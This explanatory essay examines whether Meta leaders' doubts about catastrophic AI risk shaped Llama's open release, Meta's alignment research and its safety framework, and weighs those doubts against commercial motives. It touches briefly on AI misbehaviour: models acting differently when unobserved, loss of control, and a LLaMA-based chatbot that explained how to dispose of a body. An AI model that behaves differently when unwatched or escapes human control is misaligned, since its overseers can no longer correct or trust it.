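# How leaders' doubts about catastrophic AI risk shaped Meta's release and safety decisions

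## Who decided at Meta, what they believed, and how to tell a cause from a justification

Meta, the American owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is also one of the largest developers of artificial intelligence. In 2023 it began releasing Llama, a family of large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to converse, write and code). Meta let people download Llama and run it themselves, while most of its American rivals kept their strongest models on their own servers. Several of Meta's senior people also said publicly in those years that AI did not threaten humanity in the way leaders of other laboratories feared. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, said so more bluntly than almost anyone else of his standing.

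Meta released its models, did little alignment research, wrote a safety framework in 2025 with narrow thresholds, and refused some outside commitments. Its leaders' doubts about catastrophic risk may well explain some of these decisions. But a company that had made all four for money would also have had good reason to voice the same doubts, so the doubts alone don't show why Meta made them.

### Open weights, alignment research and safety frameworks

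A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. In an open-weights release, the developer lets other people download the weights, and therefore the model itself, usually under a licence. In a closed release, people use the model through the company's own products or servers without receiving the weights. Meta calls its open-weights releases "open source". Critics dispute the term, and Fortune (2024) pointed out that Llama does not meet the definition of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a standard for what counts as open source.

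The difference matters for safety because nobody can undo an open release. A company that runs a closed model can monitor how customers use it, patch it or switch it off. The company can do none of this once other people have the weights, and those people can retrain the model to remove any built-in refusals. Meta gave the first Llama only to selected researchers, but the whole model soon leaked online. Two US senators then wrote to question whether Meta had acted irresponsibly, according to Kahn (2023), in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*.

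Alignment research is work on making AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It is narrower than "safety" at a company like Meta, where the word also covers moderating posts and protecting children. Building a filter that blocks requests for bomb recipes is safety work, while alignment research includes finding out whether a model that behaves well under test would still do so when it could misbehave without being caught. Meta's own usage has drifted from this definition. Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* defined alignment as helping each person achieve their own goals rather than the company's. Read broadly, that would include personalisation work.

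A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities or outcomes it tests for in its most advanced models, and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Some thresholds are based on capabilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help, and others on outcomes, meaning harms the model could help cause. To apply an outcome threshold, the company has to judge uplift, which is how much the model adds to someone's ability to cause harm. The people who draft a framework also have to choose which catastrophes it covers. Skeptics and worried people would most obviously disagree about whether to include loss of control, a situation in which people cannot direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, and cannot regain that ability. A framework is therefore one of the places where leaders' beliefs could show.

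### Who could decide what

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, controls the company. On 1 April 2026 he held 60.8 per cent of the voting power, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), with only about 13 per cent of the shares. Nearly all of his shares carry ten votes each, while the shares that ordinary investors buy carry one. No other director or executive held 1 per cent or more of the votes. The board can in principle replace him as chief executive, but he can outvote all other shareholders combined on who sits on the board.

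Nobody at Meta could force Zuckerberg to release a model or hold one back, so LeCun and others could shape a large decision with their beliefs only by persuading him or through work he left to them. In August 2026 he wrote that he should not be the "sole decision-maker" on superintelligence, and he gave the independent directors power to approve the safety criteria for releases. But his votes elect those directors, so it is hard to say how much this restrains him. One of them is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who has been a director since 2008 and sits on the board's risk and strategy committee. In June 2023 Andreessen published a 7,000-word essay that, in Kahn's summary, sorted people who warn of AI doom into messianic zealots and cynics who want regulation to hobble their competitors.

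LeCun had much less authority than his fame suggests. He co-founded the company's laboratory FAIR, now short for Fundamental AI Research, in 2013. He stopped directing it in 2018 and stayed on as chief AI scientist, while Joelle Pineau directed it from 2023 until she left in May 2025, according to Fortune's *Meta AI research division boss, face of company’s ‘open-source’ approach* (2025). He also did not run the teams that built Llama. In a post of 27 November 2025, which survives mainly in a summary by Blockchain News, a minor trade site, LeCun said that he had not worked directly on any Llama model. About a dozen researchers at FAIR's Paris office built the first one, and a separate product organisation called GenAI built Llama 2, 3 and 4. When he left Meta, he told the Financial Times that he had had almost nothing to do with the language-model project since the original Llama, according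 to The Decoder's summary.

By LeCun's own later account, Meta's leaders debated every week whether to open Llama 2, he and Andrew Bosworth pressed hard for release, and Zuckerberg made the decision. LeCun therefore had influence, possibly a lot of it, but it is inaccurate to say that he "released" Llama.

Bosworth has been at the company since 2006 and has been its chief technology officer since 2022. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister of Britain, spoke for Meta to governments as president of global affairs until Joel Kaplan succeeded him in January 2025. Their department matters most for the commitments that governments asked Meta to sign.

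On 30 June 2025, Zuckerberg put Meta's AI work under a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), and made Alexandr Wang its head and Meta's first chief AI officer. Wang had run Scale AI, a company that labels training data, and joined as part of Meta's $14.3 billion investment in it, during a campaign to hire from rival laboratories. MSL combined the teams for foundation models, AI products and FAIR with a new laboratory for the next generation of models, according to the memo obtained by Goldman (2025) in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*. LeCun, who had reported to the chief product officer, Chris Cox, now reported to Wang, according to a November article about LeCun's plans to leave (Fortune, 2025).

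Yann LeCun left around the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, which Fortune (2025) described as building systems that observe and interact with the physical world. At a Paris conference in 2026, recorded in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said that the new structure had pulled FAIR into short-term work and that there was talk of restricting what its researchers could publish. He did not describe a quarrel about catastrophic risk. Within about six months, the best-known skeptic had lost his standing and left, and a man with different views had taken charge of building the models, while Zuckerberg's authority had not changed.

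### What each of them believed

Risk skepticism here means the view that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or loss of control, or that such worries are premature. Some people at Meta apparently held only the second view.

LeCun held both. The word everyone remembers is "preposterous", and in June 2023 he applied it to something fairly specific: the idea that people might stumble by accident into building a superintelligent system that escapes their control before they notice. Asking about AI safety now, he told reporters in Paris, was like asking someone in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which nobody had yet invented. He was not defending the models of the day. He agreed with the worriers that language models were unreliable and hard to control, and he predicted that within a few years developers would almost completely abandon them. (They did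 not.)

In a January 2024 interview with TIME, he argued that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, because they cannot really reason or plan and they learn from too limited a source. He estimated their training text at about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, while a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through sight alone, fifty times as much. He also argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Evolution gave humans that drive because they are social animals with hierarchies, he said, and engineers need not build it into machines. He expected development to be gradual, with people adding guardrails as they go. On misuse, he cited a RAND Corporation study that, as he read it, had found current systems no help to someone looking for a bioweapon recipe. He allowed that future systems were "a different story", but he still favoured opening the technology widely so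 that well-meaning people would stay ahead of bad ones.

If language models lead nowhere dangerous, releasing today's weights is safe, but the same may not be true of their successors. His claim about domination also covers systems at or above human level, and it bears directly on whether alignment research is urgent. In 2026, after leaving Meta, he still said that there was no path from language models to human-level AI, and he called people who would block the technology because they consider it dangerous "medieval obscurantist". Whether he is right is a separate question from whether his conviction changed anything at Meta.

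Clegg's stated view was narrower. In July 2023, just after Meta announced Llama 2, he told the BBC that many existential warnings concerned models that did not yet exist, and that the models Meta was opening were "quite stupid" (Taylor, 2023, *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually*). He argued only that the worry was premature, so someone who agreed with him could still oppose releasing a superintelligent model.

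Bosworth's recorded position, as LeCun describes it, is about releasing models and doesn't show what Bosworth thinks about extinction. Someone might want open models because they help recruitment or because he distrusts his competitors. Kaplan's best-known intervention on AI was his announcement in July 2025 that Meta would not sign the European Union's code of practice, and his objections were legal uncertainty and overreach. This evidence isn't enough to classify either man as a risk skeptic.

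Zuckerberg's view matters most, and it is harder to pin down. In 2024 he argued that open source was necessary for a good AI future because it spreads power and lets people deploy the technology more safely. He also said on a podcast that year that opening a model might no longer be safe if AI capabilities changed significantly (Fortune, 2025). By July 2025 he was writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. In his August 2026 essay he complains that talk among AI developers is "so filled with doom", but he also lists human control over superintelligence among the concerns to address. He thinks the chief danger is that one company, government or AI gathers too much power, and that the remedy is to spread superintelligence widely. Platformer objected that this redefines AI safety as a question of who has power,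 when the pressing question is whether anyone can control the systems at all. The objection seems fair, but Zuckerberg disagrees with the safety researchers about the remedy and only partly about the danger, so LeCun's word "preposterous" does not describe his view.

Wang is clearly not a skeptic of catastrophic AI risk. On 22 November 2026, he wrote that superintelligence was arriving. A mathematician at Anthropic had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's Claude model, which other mathematicians had not yet checked. Wang found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human limits (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). He found it equally hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable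 than themselves (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he added. After a public outcry, he said he had meant that the path was not inevitable. He cited Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model and Zuckerberg's call for most computing power to serve customers rather than self-improving AI.

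Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, placed his remarks among several rebukes by competitors to a view common inside Anthropic, that people should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. A rival's executive has reasons to say such things beyond believing them, and worried statements deserve the same suspicion as reassuring ones. Even so, his remarks differ noticeably from Zuckerberg's position. Three months earlier, Zuckerberg had written that letting an AI direct its own goals was "not inherently harmful by itself", provided that people overall kept the balance of power.

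### Three roles for a belief, and a fourth possibility

A belief can relate to a decision in three ways. It is a driving cause if the decision would have been different without it. It is a permissive cause if it removed an objection to something the company wanted for other reasons. It is a justification if people cited it to defend a decision they had made on other grounds.

Driving and permissive causes are easy to confuse, because in both cases a leader with the opposite belief might have decided otherwise. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether Zuckerberg would have made the same choice if he had never formed an opinion about catastrophic risk, and whether he would have made it if he had been as worried as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

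| Role of the belief | If he had held no view of the risk | If he had been seriously worried |
|---|---|---|
| Driving cause | Different decision | Different decision |
| Permissive cause | Same decision | An objection arises, and might prevail |
| Justification | Same decision | Same decision, with another defence |

No company spends a fortune training a model and then gives it away merely because the model is harmless. It needs a further reason, such as weakening a competitor or spreading power. Skepticism about catastrophic risk therefore probably did no more than permit the release of weights, while another motive drove it. Skepticism could more easily have driven omissions, because a company that sees no danger has all the reason it needs to skip the alignment team and leave loss of control out of its framework. It may also have made no difference, if the company would have saved the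 money anyway.

The fourth possibility is that business interest produced both the belief and the decision. A firm that gains from open models may come to find the arguments for their safety convincing, without anyone lying. It may also promote people who already believe those arguments. Every side can make this charge, and LeCun said in 2023 that the companies calling for licences wanted to suppress open competitors and start-ups. In his own case, the timing is some evidence against it, since he kept attacking the safety arguments after Meta had stopped paying him. But his company, AMI Labs, is a bet that language models are a dead end, so he still has an interest in the part of his view that concerns them.

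### Five tests

The simplest test is the order of events, because a belief formed after a decision cannot have caused it. LeCun used the word "preposterous" a month before Llama 2, so his remark passes. Clegg, whose job was to defend the decision, said "quite stupid" just after the announcement, so his fails. Passing proves little, since many things precede a decision without affecting it. The test can also wrongly rule out a belief, because a public remark shows only that the speaker held the view by that date, and Clegg may have thought the models stupid for months before he said so.

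Insiders can report which arguments people made in the room, which dates can't show, but their accounts have to be weighed against their interests. LeCun is the main witness to the Llama 2 debate. He tells the story as the head of a new company and a campaigner for open AI, and it suits him to have been on the winning side. His statements that he had little to do with Llama are more believable, since they give up credit for a famous product. But they also distance him from Llama 4, whose published benchmark results he has said the team "fudged a little bit". Even a perfectly honest witness can report only what was said to Zuckerberg. Only Zuckerberg could say which arguments persuaded him, and even he may not know.

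Internal dissent is useful evidence because an objection forces the winning side to answer it. Suppose somebody at Meta argued that a release was too dangerous and lost. Skepticism helped cause the decision if leaders dismissed the objection because they thought the danger was imaginary, but not if they did so because the product was late. LeCun's account of weekly debates implies that somebody was arguing the other side. The absence of dissent is much harder to interpret. People who worry about extinction tend not to apply to a lab whose chief scientist ridicules the idea, so silence might mean that nobody needed persuading or that worried people had gone elsewhere.

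Comparing Meta with other companies gives only weak evidence about whether its leaders' beliefs caused its decisions. OpenAI's leaders were more worried than Meta's and kept their models closed; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, said in 2023 that sharing them openly had been wrong. But OpenAI also made its money by selling access to those models, which would have been a sufficient reason on its own. The informative cases are those in which leaders' beliefs and business interests favor different choices, such as worried leaders who publish weights or skeptics who don't. Firms with quite different businesses also help a little. Mistral, a French start-up that former Meta and DeepMind researchers founded in 2023, publishes weights without a large advertising income, which at least rules out the idea that only a company with Meta's income would do it. Because there are so few companies, and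 any two differ in so many ways, comparisons can rule out an explanation more easily than they can confirm one.

The last test is to see what happened when people or circumstances changed. If Meta kept to a decision after the skeptics had left, their skepticism was not what sustained it. If Meta reversed a decision while the beliefs of the person in charge stayed the same, those beliefs were never enough to sustain it. Meta is an unusually good subject for this test because so much changed there in 2025 and 2026, but the changes came close together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Wang's arrival, LeCun's departure, the poor reception of Llama 4 and a new stage in the race with other laboratories all came within about a year, so a policy change that followed them cannot be credited to any one of them without further evidence. Zuckerberg was the decision-maker throughout, so anyone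 explaining a large reversal has to show what changed for him: his view of the danger, his advisers, or what Meta stood to gain.

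## What Meta stood to gain from open models: competition, cost and hiring

Almost all of Meta's money comes from advertising. In 2023, the year of the first two Llamas, advertising brought in $131.9 billion (Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call*, 2024), about 98 per cent of the company's total revenue of $134.9 billion (Meta, 2024). Meta did not sell access to language models, as OpenAI did, so it would not lose sales income by giving one away.

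Someone who thinks business reasons alone explain Meta's conduct can use this difference to account for much of it without mentioning anyone's opinion about extinction.

### How a free model can pay

Training is the expensive part of making a language model, and Meta would have paid for it whether or not it released the weights. Zuckerberg said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI* in April 2025 that the decision to open a model was "downstream from the decision to build it". Meta built Llama because it wanted a model tuned to its own products. It then had to decide only whether it would gain more than it lost by publishing the weights.

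By releasing Llama openly, Meta gave up income it could have earned by selling access, but Zuckerberg thought the loss was small. He said Meta had always earned more by using an extra AI chip to improve its recommendations or advertising than it would have by using it to serve outside customers. When Meta launched a paid Llama service that month, he said it would charge roughly what the service cost to provide and that he did not expect a large business from it.

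The benefit is harder to see, and the usual explanation involves complements. Complements are products that people use together, such as cars and petrol, so a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. A carmaker would therefore like petrol to be a commodity, sold by many suppliers at close to cost. Business writers call a deliberate attempt to make it one "commoditising a complement".

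In an example with invented numbers, a social network earns $3 a month in advertising from every small business that runs an AI sales assistant in its messaging app. Each assistant needs a language model, and a rival company charges $4 a month for access to one. Running the assistant costs another $1 a month, and at a total of $5, a million businesses use one. The network then publishes a model that is about as good. Businesses no longer have to pay the access fee, so their cost falls to $1 a month, and three million of them use an assistant.

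| Per month, invented figures | Rival charges for the model | Network gives a model away |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an assistant | $5 | $1 |
| Businesses using one | 1 million | 3 million |
| Network's advertising income from them | $3 million | $9 million |
| Rival's income from model access | $4 million | $0 |

The network gains $6 million a month. That figure excludes the cost of training the model because the network needed the model anyway. If the rival had published its own model, the rival would have lost the same $4 million and gained nothing, since it has no advertising to sell.

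The example is loosely based on a business that Zuckerberg described to Stratechery. Selling through Meta's messaging apps is already common in Thailand and Vietnam, where wages are low enough for companies to pay people to answer customers' messages. He thought the two were Meta's sixth and seventh largest countries by revenue, though he wasn't sure of the exact ranking. Their economies rank only in the thirties. AI agents could make the same service affordable elsewhere.

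A low price for access to a closed model would also help attract developers. But they would have to trust the price to last, and Zuckerberg argued that the owner of a closed service can change the service overnight or refuse requests it dislikes. Nobody can do that to a model that a developer has already downloaded. This permanence adds to the commercial appeal of an open release, though it also makes the release risky.

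Zuckerberg said that games and apps built on Facebook had grown to about a fifth of the company's business by the time it went public in 2012, but that Apple's rules left that platform without much of a future as people moved to phones. He cited this history as part of the reason Meta believed in an open platform. Losing that business may have made him want to keep any single AI company from gaining a position like Apple's, whatever he thinks about the dangers of AI.

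The licence also fits a competitive motive. According to GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* (early 2024), a company with 700 million monthly users could not use Llama without a separate licence from Meta. That condition affects very few companies apart from Meta's largest competitors. It makes much more sense if Meta wanted outsiders to build on Llama without helping Google or TikTok than if Meta was acting on a general belief that everyone should have the technology.

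### What Zuckerberg told investors

On an earnings call in April 2023, two months after the first Llama, an analyst asked Zuckerberg about open systems. He answered that, unlike some other companies in the field, "we're not selling a cloud computing service", so Meta had no reason to keep its software infrastructure to itself (Rev, 2023). He named Google, Microsoft and Amazon as companies with different incentives. He said Meta's products would stay closed, but he expected to push for openness in the basic models underneath them.

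Zuckerberg relied on two precedents, PyTorch and the Open Compute Project. PyTorch is a software library that Meta released for building and training neural networks. Outsiders improve it, and Meta's own engineers use it every day. Through the Open Compute Project, Meta shares designs for servers and data centres. When other companies order equipment to the same designs, manufacturers produce more of it and the price falls for Meta too. The Stack (2023) quoted Zuckerberg as saying that both projects had brought "innovation and scale efficiency" into Meta's infrastructure. In his open letter of July 2024, he said that Open Compute had saved Meta billions of dollars.

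On the call of 1 February 2024, he gave his fullest explanation of how Meta benefited from open models. He said that outside scrutiny and development made open software safer, more secure and cheaper to run. If the industry standardised on Llama, Meta could more easily bring other people's innovations into its products. Openness also helped it recruit. He argued that Meta lost little by releasing its models, because other open models would exist anyway and its real advantages lay in its data and products. He did not list weakening the companies that sold closed models as a benefit, so that motive is an inference from the licence and the economics.

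The list of benefits Zuckerberg gave investors is good evidence that he saw a business case for release. It is weaker evidence that the business case persuaded him, because investors would not have liked to hear that he was giving away an expensive asset on principle. The list mentions safety only once, as a reason for release. He called it one of the most important issues in AI and argued that more people would find and fix the flaws. He could have said this whether he had considered catastrophic misuse and dismissed it or had never considered it.

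The timing also suggests that Meta discovered the economic case for open models after releasing the first Llama, rather than releasing it for that reason. On the April 2023 call, when the model was already out, Zuckerberg said there was "a lot to figure out", and Stratechery judged at the time that Meta sensed an opportunity in open source but was not yet sure how to take advantage of it. The economics could still have guided the release of Llama 2 that July.

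### Where the comparison with servers breaks down

Open Compute lowers the price of hardware that Meta buys, but Meta makes its own language models instead of buying them. Zuckerberg's interviewer at Stratechery raised this difficulty in 2025 when he asked what the economic payoff of opening Llama was. Zuckerberg mostly explained why Meta needed to build a model.

He went on to describe four ways of making money from AI: making advertising more effective, holding people's attention for longer with better recommendations and generated content, answering customers' messages for businesses, and supporting new products such as the Meta AI assistant. Meta needs a good model for all of these, but none of them obviously requires that anyone else have the weights. Even the sales assistant in the invented example may not require it. Zuckerberg planned for Meta to offer businesses an agent for free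 and take a fee on the additional sales, which can make assistants cheap without Meta publishing anything.

The industry also had not standardised on Llama as he had hoped. Meta had talked to other companies about sharing the cost of training, but they had not reached an agreement. Firms he had expected to save money by adopting Llama had started building their own models. He still thought rising costs might force some of them to give up eventually, but his financial plans assumed that Meta would pay for everything.

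The economic evidence that opening Llama cost Meta little is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it was lucrative. Outside engineers improved the model, which David Evan Harris, a former research manager for responsible AI at Meta, described to GZERO Media as "free labor". Cheaper models probably hurt some competitors. But Meta could have kept Llama closed in 2023 and lost very little.

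Zuckerberg's beliefs matter more because the gain from opening Llama was modest and uncertain. A chief executive who seriously feared a catastrophe would have had little reason to take the risk for so little, though even a worried one might have talked himself into it for tens of billions of dollars a year. Skepticism would then have allowed the release without motivating it, and never having thought much about the danger would have had the same effect.

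### Hiring as a reason of its own

Recruitment could have justified open releases even if nobody outside Meta had improved Llama. Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that people want to work on open systems that many others will adopt, and that hiring the best of them was "a very big deal". GZERO Media listed the need to attract talent among the pressures on him when he agreed to release the original Llama.

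The reasoning is simplest for academics, whose careers depend on published work. A company that keeps its results secret asks them to give up part of what they work for. LeCun kept his professorship at New York University while he worked at Meta. At FAIR, the freedom to publish was in effect part of the compensation, and it cost Meta far less than a salary large enough to replace it. However, a laboratory can publish papers without publishing weights, so this explains FAIR's general culture better than it explains the release of a particular model.

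Openness also did not keep people from leaving. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who co-wrote the original Llama paper, left in 2023 and helped found Mistral. By May 2025, according to Business Insider, only three of the paper's fourteen authors still worked at Meta. Goldman (2025), in *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*, listed other losses, including three AI researchers who started a company called Yutori and an engineering leader who had run the team behind PyTorch. Boris Cherny, a software engineer, went to Anthropic and created its programming tool Claude Code. Unlike Mistral, Anthropic did not publish weights, so Cherny's move suggests that openness was not decisive for everyone Meta wanted to keep.

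In 2025 Meta began to recruit differently. Zuckerberg was unhappy with the company's course on Llama 4, and that April he telephoned Alexandr Wang for advice. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Wang sent him a long memo two days later. Its first principle was that a few exceptional people matter more than a large staff, and it also recommended being willing to start from scratch. Meta then invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for 49 per cent of the company, valuing the whole at about $29 billion.

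Goldman reported in June that Meta had offered dozens of leading researchers packages worth from a few million dollars to hundreds of millions. Some accepted. A venture capitalist claimed to have heard of three cases in which Meta still lost the candidate to OpenAI or Anthropic.

There is some evidence that FAIR's researchers pushed Meta towards openness, since LeCun pressed for the release of Llama 2 and later complained about talk of restricting publication. The evidence that the 2025 recruits pushed Meta away from openness is only circumstantial. Many of them came from companies that don't release their best models, which shows that they could tolerate secrecy, but not that they argued for it at Meta.

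A simpler explanation is that Meta had used openness to attract researchers it could not, or did not want to, win with money alone. Once it was willing to pay nine figures, openness was no longer much use for recruiting. It may even have become a disadvantage, because a company that has just paid that much for a team's know-how has a reason to stop competitors from reading it in a paper. Either way, a reason for publishing weights became weaker in the summer of 2025 without anyone having to argue for secrecy or change their mind about the danger of AI.

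### What changes when Meta has something to sell

In April 2023 Zuckerberg had based his argument on Meta not being a cloud company. By late 2025 he was telling investors that Meta might sell spare capacity or model access if it built more than it needed, according to a summary by the brokerage Longport. On 1 July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Meta was planning a cloud business. *Meta Plans Cloud Business to Take on Big Tech Rivals* (PYMNTS, 2026) says the business would sell both computing power and access to models. Meta's shares rose more than 10 per cent, according to *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (The News International, 2026). About a week later Zuckerberg confirmed that Meta was exploring selling AI computing power (Dina, *Zuckerberg: an AI cloud business for Meta 'makes sense'*, 2026).

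Meta also has a consumer product to protect. Muse, an AI agent that does tasks such as shopping for its users, launched in the United States in September 2026. By late October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026). Over a quarter of users shop with it, and their average purchase is more than $200. Zuckerberg told analysts that Muse could eventually earn more per user than Facebook or Instagram. He expected the money to come from subscriptions, advertisements and tools for online commerce (MarketWatch, *Meta's stock rises as investors glimpse an opportunity*, 2026).

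On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder, its most advanced model up to then. Faridi (2026), in *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks*, linked the effort behind it to earning subscription income outside advertising. The model's weights are closed. Developers pay $4 per million tokens (fragments of words) they send to the model and $20 per million it returns (ModelIndex, *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). A stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, is available only to subscribers to Meta's programming product (Kanchwala, *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

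These sales change the answer in the invented example. Suppose the network earns $8 million a month by selling access to its best model, and would lose all of it by publishing the weights. Publishing would bring in $6 million of extra advertising, leaving the network $2 million worse off. It would still gain from giving away a smaller or older model that it doesn't sell. So the same motive can produce both open and closed releases, without any change in what Zuckerberg believes about risk.

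Meta can also push prices down without releasing a model's weights. In August 2026 it offered its closed Muse Spark 1.2 model at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, with a "Contributor" plan at $0.10 and $0.20, according to Gizchina's *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut* (2026). Competitors that sell model access have to respond to such prices whether or not the weights are available.

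Meta had barely begun to earn the new income, which weakens this explanation. PPC Land (2026) reported advertising revenue of $59.36 billion for the second quarter of 2026. That was about 98 per cent of Meta's total revenue of $60.8 billion, the same share as in 2023. If Meta closed its best models for a business reason, the reason was income it still expected to earn.

Meta's costs, however, had changed. Capital spending, most of it now for AI infrastructure, was $72.2 billion in 2025, and in October 2026 Meta expected to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion that year, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). It spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter alone. Free cash flow, the cash left over after such investment, was minus $2.1 billion, the first negative figure since 2012, according to MarketWatch. In the interview *Muse Wonder: Zuckerberg and Wang's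 $100B AI* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Zuckerberg recalled committing $100 billion or $200 billion before he had seen the models it would pay for. Witman reported that Susan Li, the finance chief, repeatedly warned Wang that the financial result would be very bad if the model failed. When its models were a by-product of the advertising business, Meta could be relaxed about what they earned. Investors are much less likely to accept that attitude toward a model on which the company has staked a year or more of spending.

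### Safety decisions that the economics leaves open

Financial motives explain Meta's releases better than its choices about alignment research. A team of a hundred alignment researchers, each costing a million dollars a year, would cost $100 million a year. That is less than a thousandth of Meta's capital spending in 2026, and about a third of one per cent of the $30 billion or so that it planned to spend in 2023, so Meta could easily have afforded the team. Computing power is a more plausible constraint. Zuckerberg said that Meta allocates chips by comparing what different teams would do with them, and alignment research would compare badly with Instagram on revenue. But someone who believed that the research might prevent a disaster would not have judged it by its revenue.

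The choice of which catastrophes to include in a safety framework has even less to do with the business model. Meta had a commercial interest in setting thresholds too high for its models to reach, but that gave it no reason to prefer one kind of catastrophe over another. Promising to test for loss of control would have restricted it little while its models were far from capable of it. Commercial interest explains resistance to some outside commitments better than others. A company that publishes weights has an interest in refusing rules that would make it responsible for what strangers do with them, but it has much less to lose from promising to test its own models and publish the results.

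## Why Meta opened its models in 2023 and 2024

In November 2022, Meta's AI research lab, FAIR, released Galactica, a chatbot trained on scientific texts, and gave the public free access to the model itself. Galactica cited papers that did not exist and wrote about the benefits of eating crushed glass. According to *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024), Meta's researchers shut it down after three days of criticism, twelve days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

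LeCun thought caution was holding Meta back. In January 2023, he wrote that Google and Meta were able to release something like ChatGPT but unwilling to do so. Fast Company Middle East's *Why Meta's Yann LeCun isn't buying the AI doomer narrative* interpreted this as a nudge to his bosses, who had often held technology back for fear of lawsuits and public anger.

### LLaMA and the leak

About six weeks after ChatGPT appeared, LeCun visited Meta's headquarters in California and told Zuckerberg, in a lunch queue, that Meta had to match OpenAI. He warned that websites like Facebook and Instagram could go extinct. The New York Times (2023) reported the conversation, citing a person familiar with it. LeCun had long argued that Meta's technology would improve much faster, and the company could catch up, if outsiders could see the code. At dinner that evening, Zuckerberg told LeCun he thought LeCun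 was right.

LeCun's colleagues in Paris already had a model, then called Genesis, almost ready to publish. When they asked for permission, Meta's legal and policy teams objected. They reminded Zuckerberg of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation on Facebook and of the scrutiny that followed the 2016 election. They argued that Meta would take the blame if bad people used the model. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned him that an open release could attract regulators already pursuing the company.

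The lawyers expected ordinary misuse of Genesis, and they expected the public to judge Meta more harshly for it than it would judge a company with a cleaner history. As far as anyone has reported, they did not predict catastrophic harm, such as Genesis helping someone build a weapon or people losing control of it.

Zuckerberg announced his decision in late January, and it only partly opened the model. In February Meta offered the model, renamed LLaMA, to researchers who applied for access, without a commercial licence. LeCun explained on X that people had thrown "vitriol at our face" the last time Meta made a language model available to everyone. Meta seems to have restricted access more because it feared another Galactica than because of any finding about what LLaMA could do.

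Meta's restriction on access to LLaMA lasted about a week. Meta gave the model to 4,000 outside researchers and received more than 100,000 requests for access. On 3 March somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies. It also said it would keep its open research practices, Fortune (2023) reported.

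The leak gave Meta an unapproved trial of full openness, but the access Meta had approved also caused trouble. Meta had given the weights to researchers at Stanford, as VentureBeat reported, and they built a chatbot on LLaMA and put a demonstration online. One Stanford researcher got the chatbot to explain how to dispose of a body without being caught. In a private chat, he compared releasing the technology to leaving a grenade in a grocery store. Stanford took the demonstration down.

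LeCun answered such worries in a New York Times report of May 2023, which the NZ Herald republished. He said that small numbers of people could already produce disinformation and hate speech, and that social networks could stop such material from spreading. This answer is reasonable for propaganda, which does little until it reaches an audience, but poor for malware, which does not need one. In the same interview he gave a competitive reason for openness: "The platform that will win will be the open one." He said this two months before Llama 2 was released, so it is good evidence of what he was arguing while the question was still undecided.

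### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law, wrote to Zuckerberg (US Senate letter, 2023). They charged that Meta must have expected LLaMA to spread and appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk beforehand. When the senators asked both LLaMA and ChatGPT for a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and begs for money, ChatGPT refused but LLaMA wrote it.

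The senators listed harms such as spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. A week earlier, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, but the senators did not address it. They also accepted much of Meta's case, writing that open models help outside researchers find flaws and that they prevent a few companies from dominating the field. But they objected that, at that stage of the technology, the owner of a central service could respond to abuse and Meta could not.

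One of their questions was whether Meta had a policy for deciding when a model should not be public, for example because it was highly capable at a particular task. Meta did not publish such rules until 2025.

### The argument over Llama 2

The leak also showed Meta's leaders how many people wanted the model. Developers and researchers wrote directly to Zuckerberg, Bosworth and LeCun, and the leaders began weekly calls about whether to open the next version. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who then led FAIR, wanted a wide release. In Goldman's account, they believed openness would make Llama 2 more powerful sooner and at lower cost, which would help a company that most people thought was losing the AI race.

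Other executives objected that customers who got used to a free product might never pay for one. They also warned that someone could use the model to carry out a series of hacks, with serious legal consequences for Meta. Goldman does not name these executives. Newstead may well have been one of them, given what she had said in January, but this is a guess.

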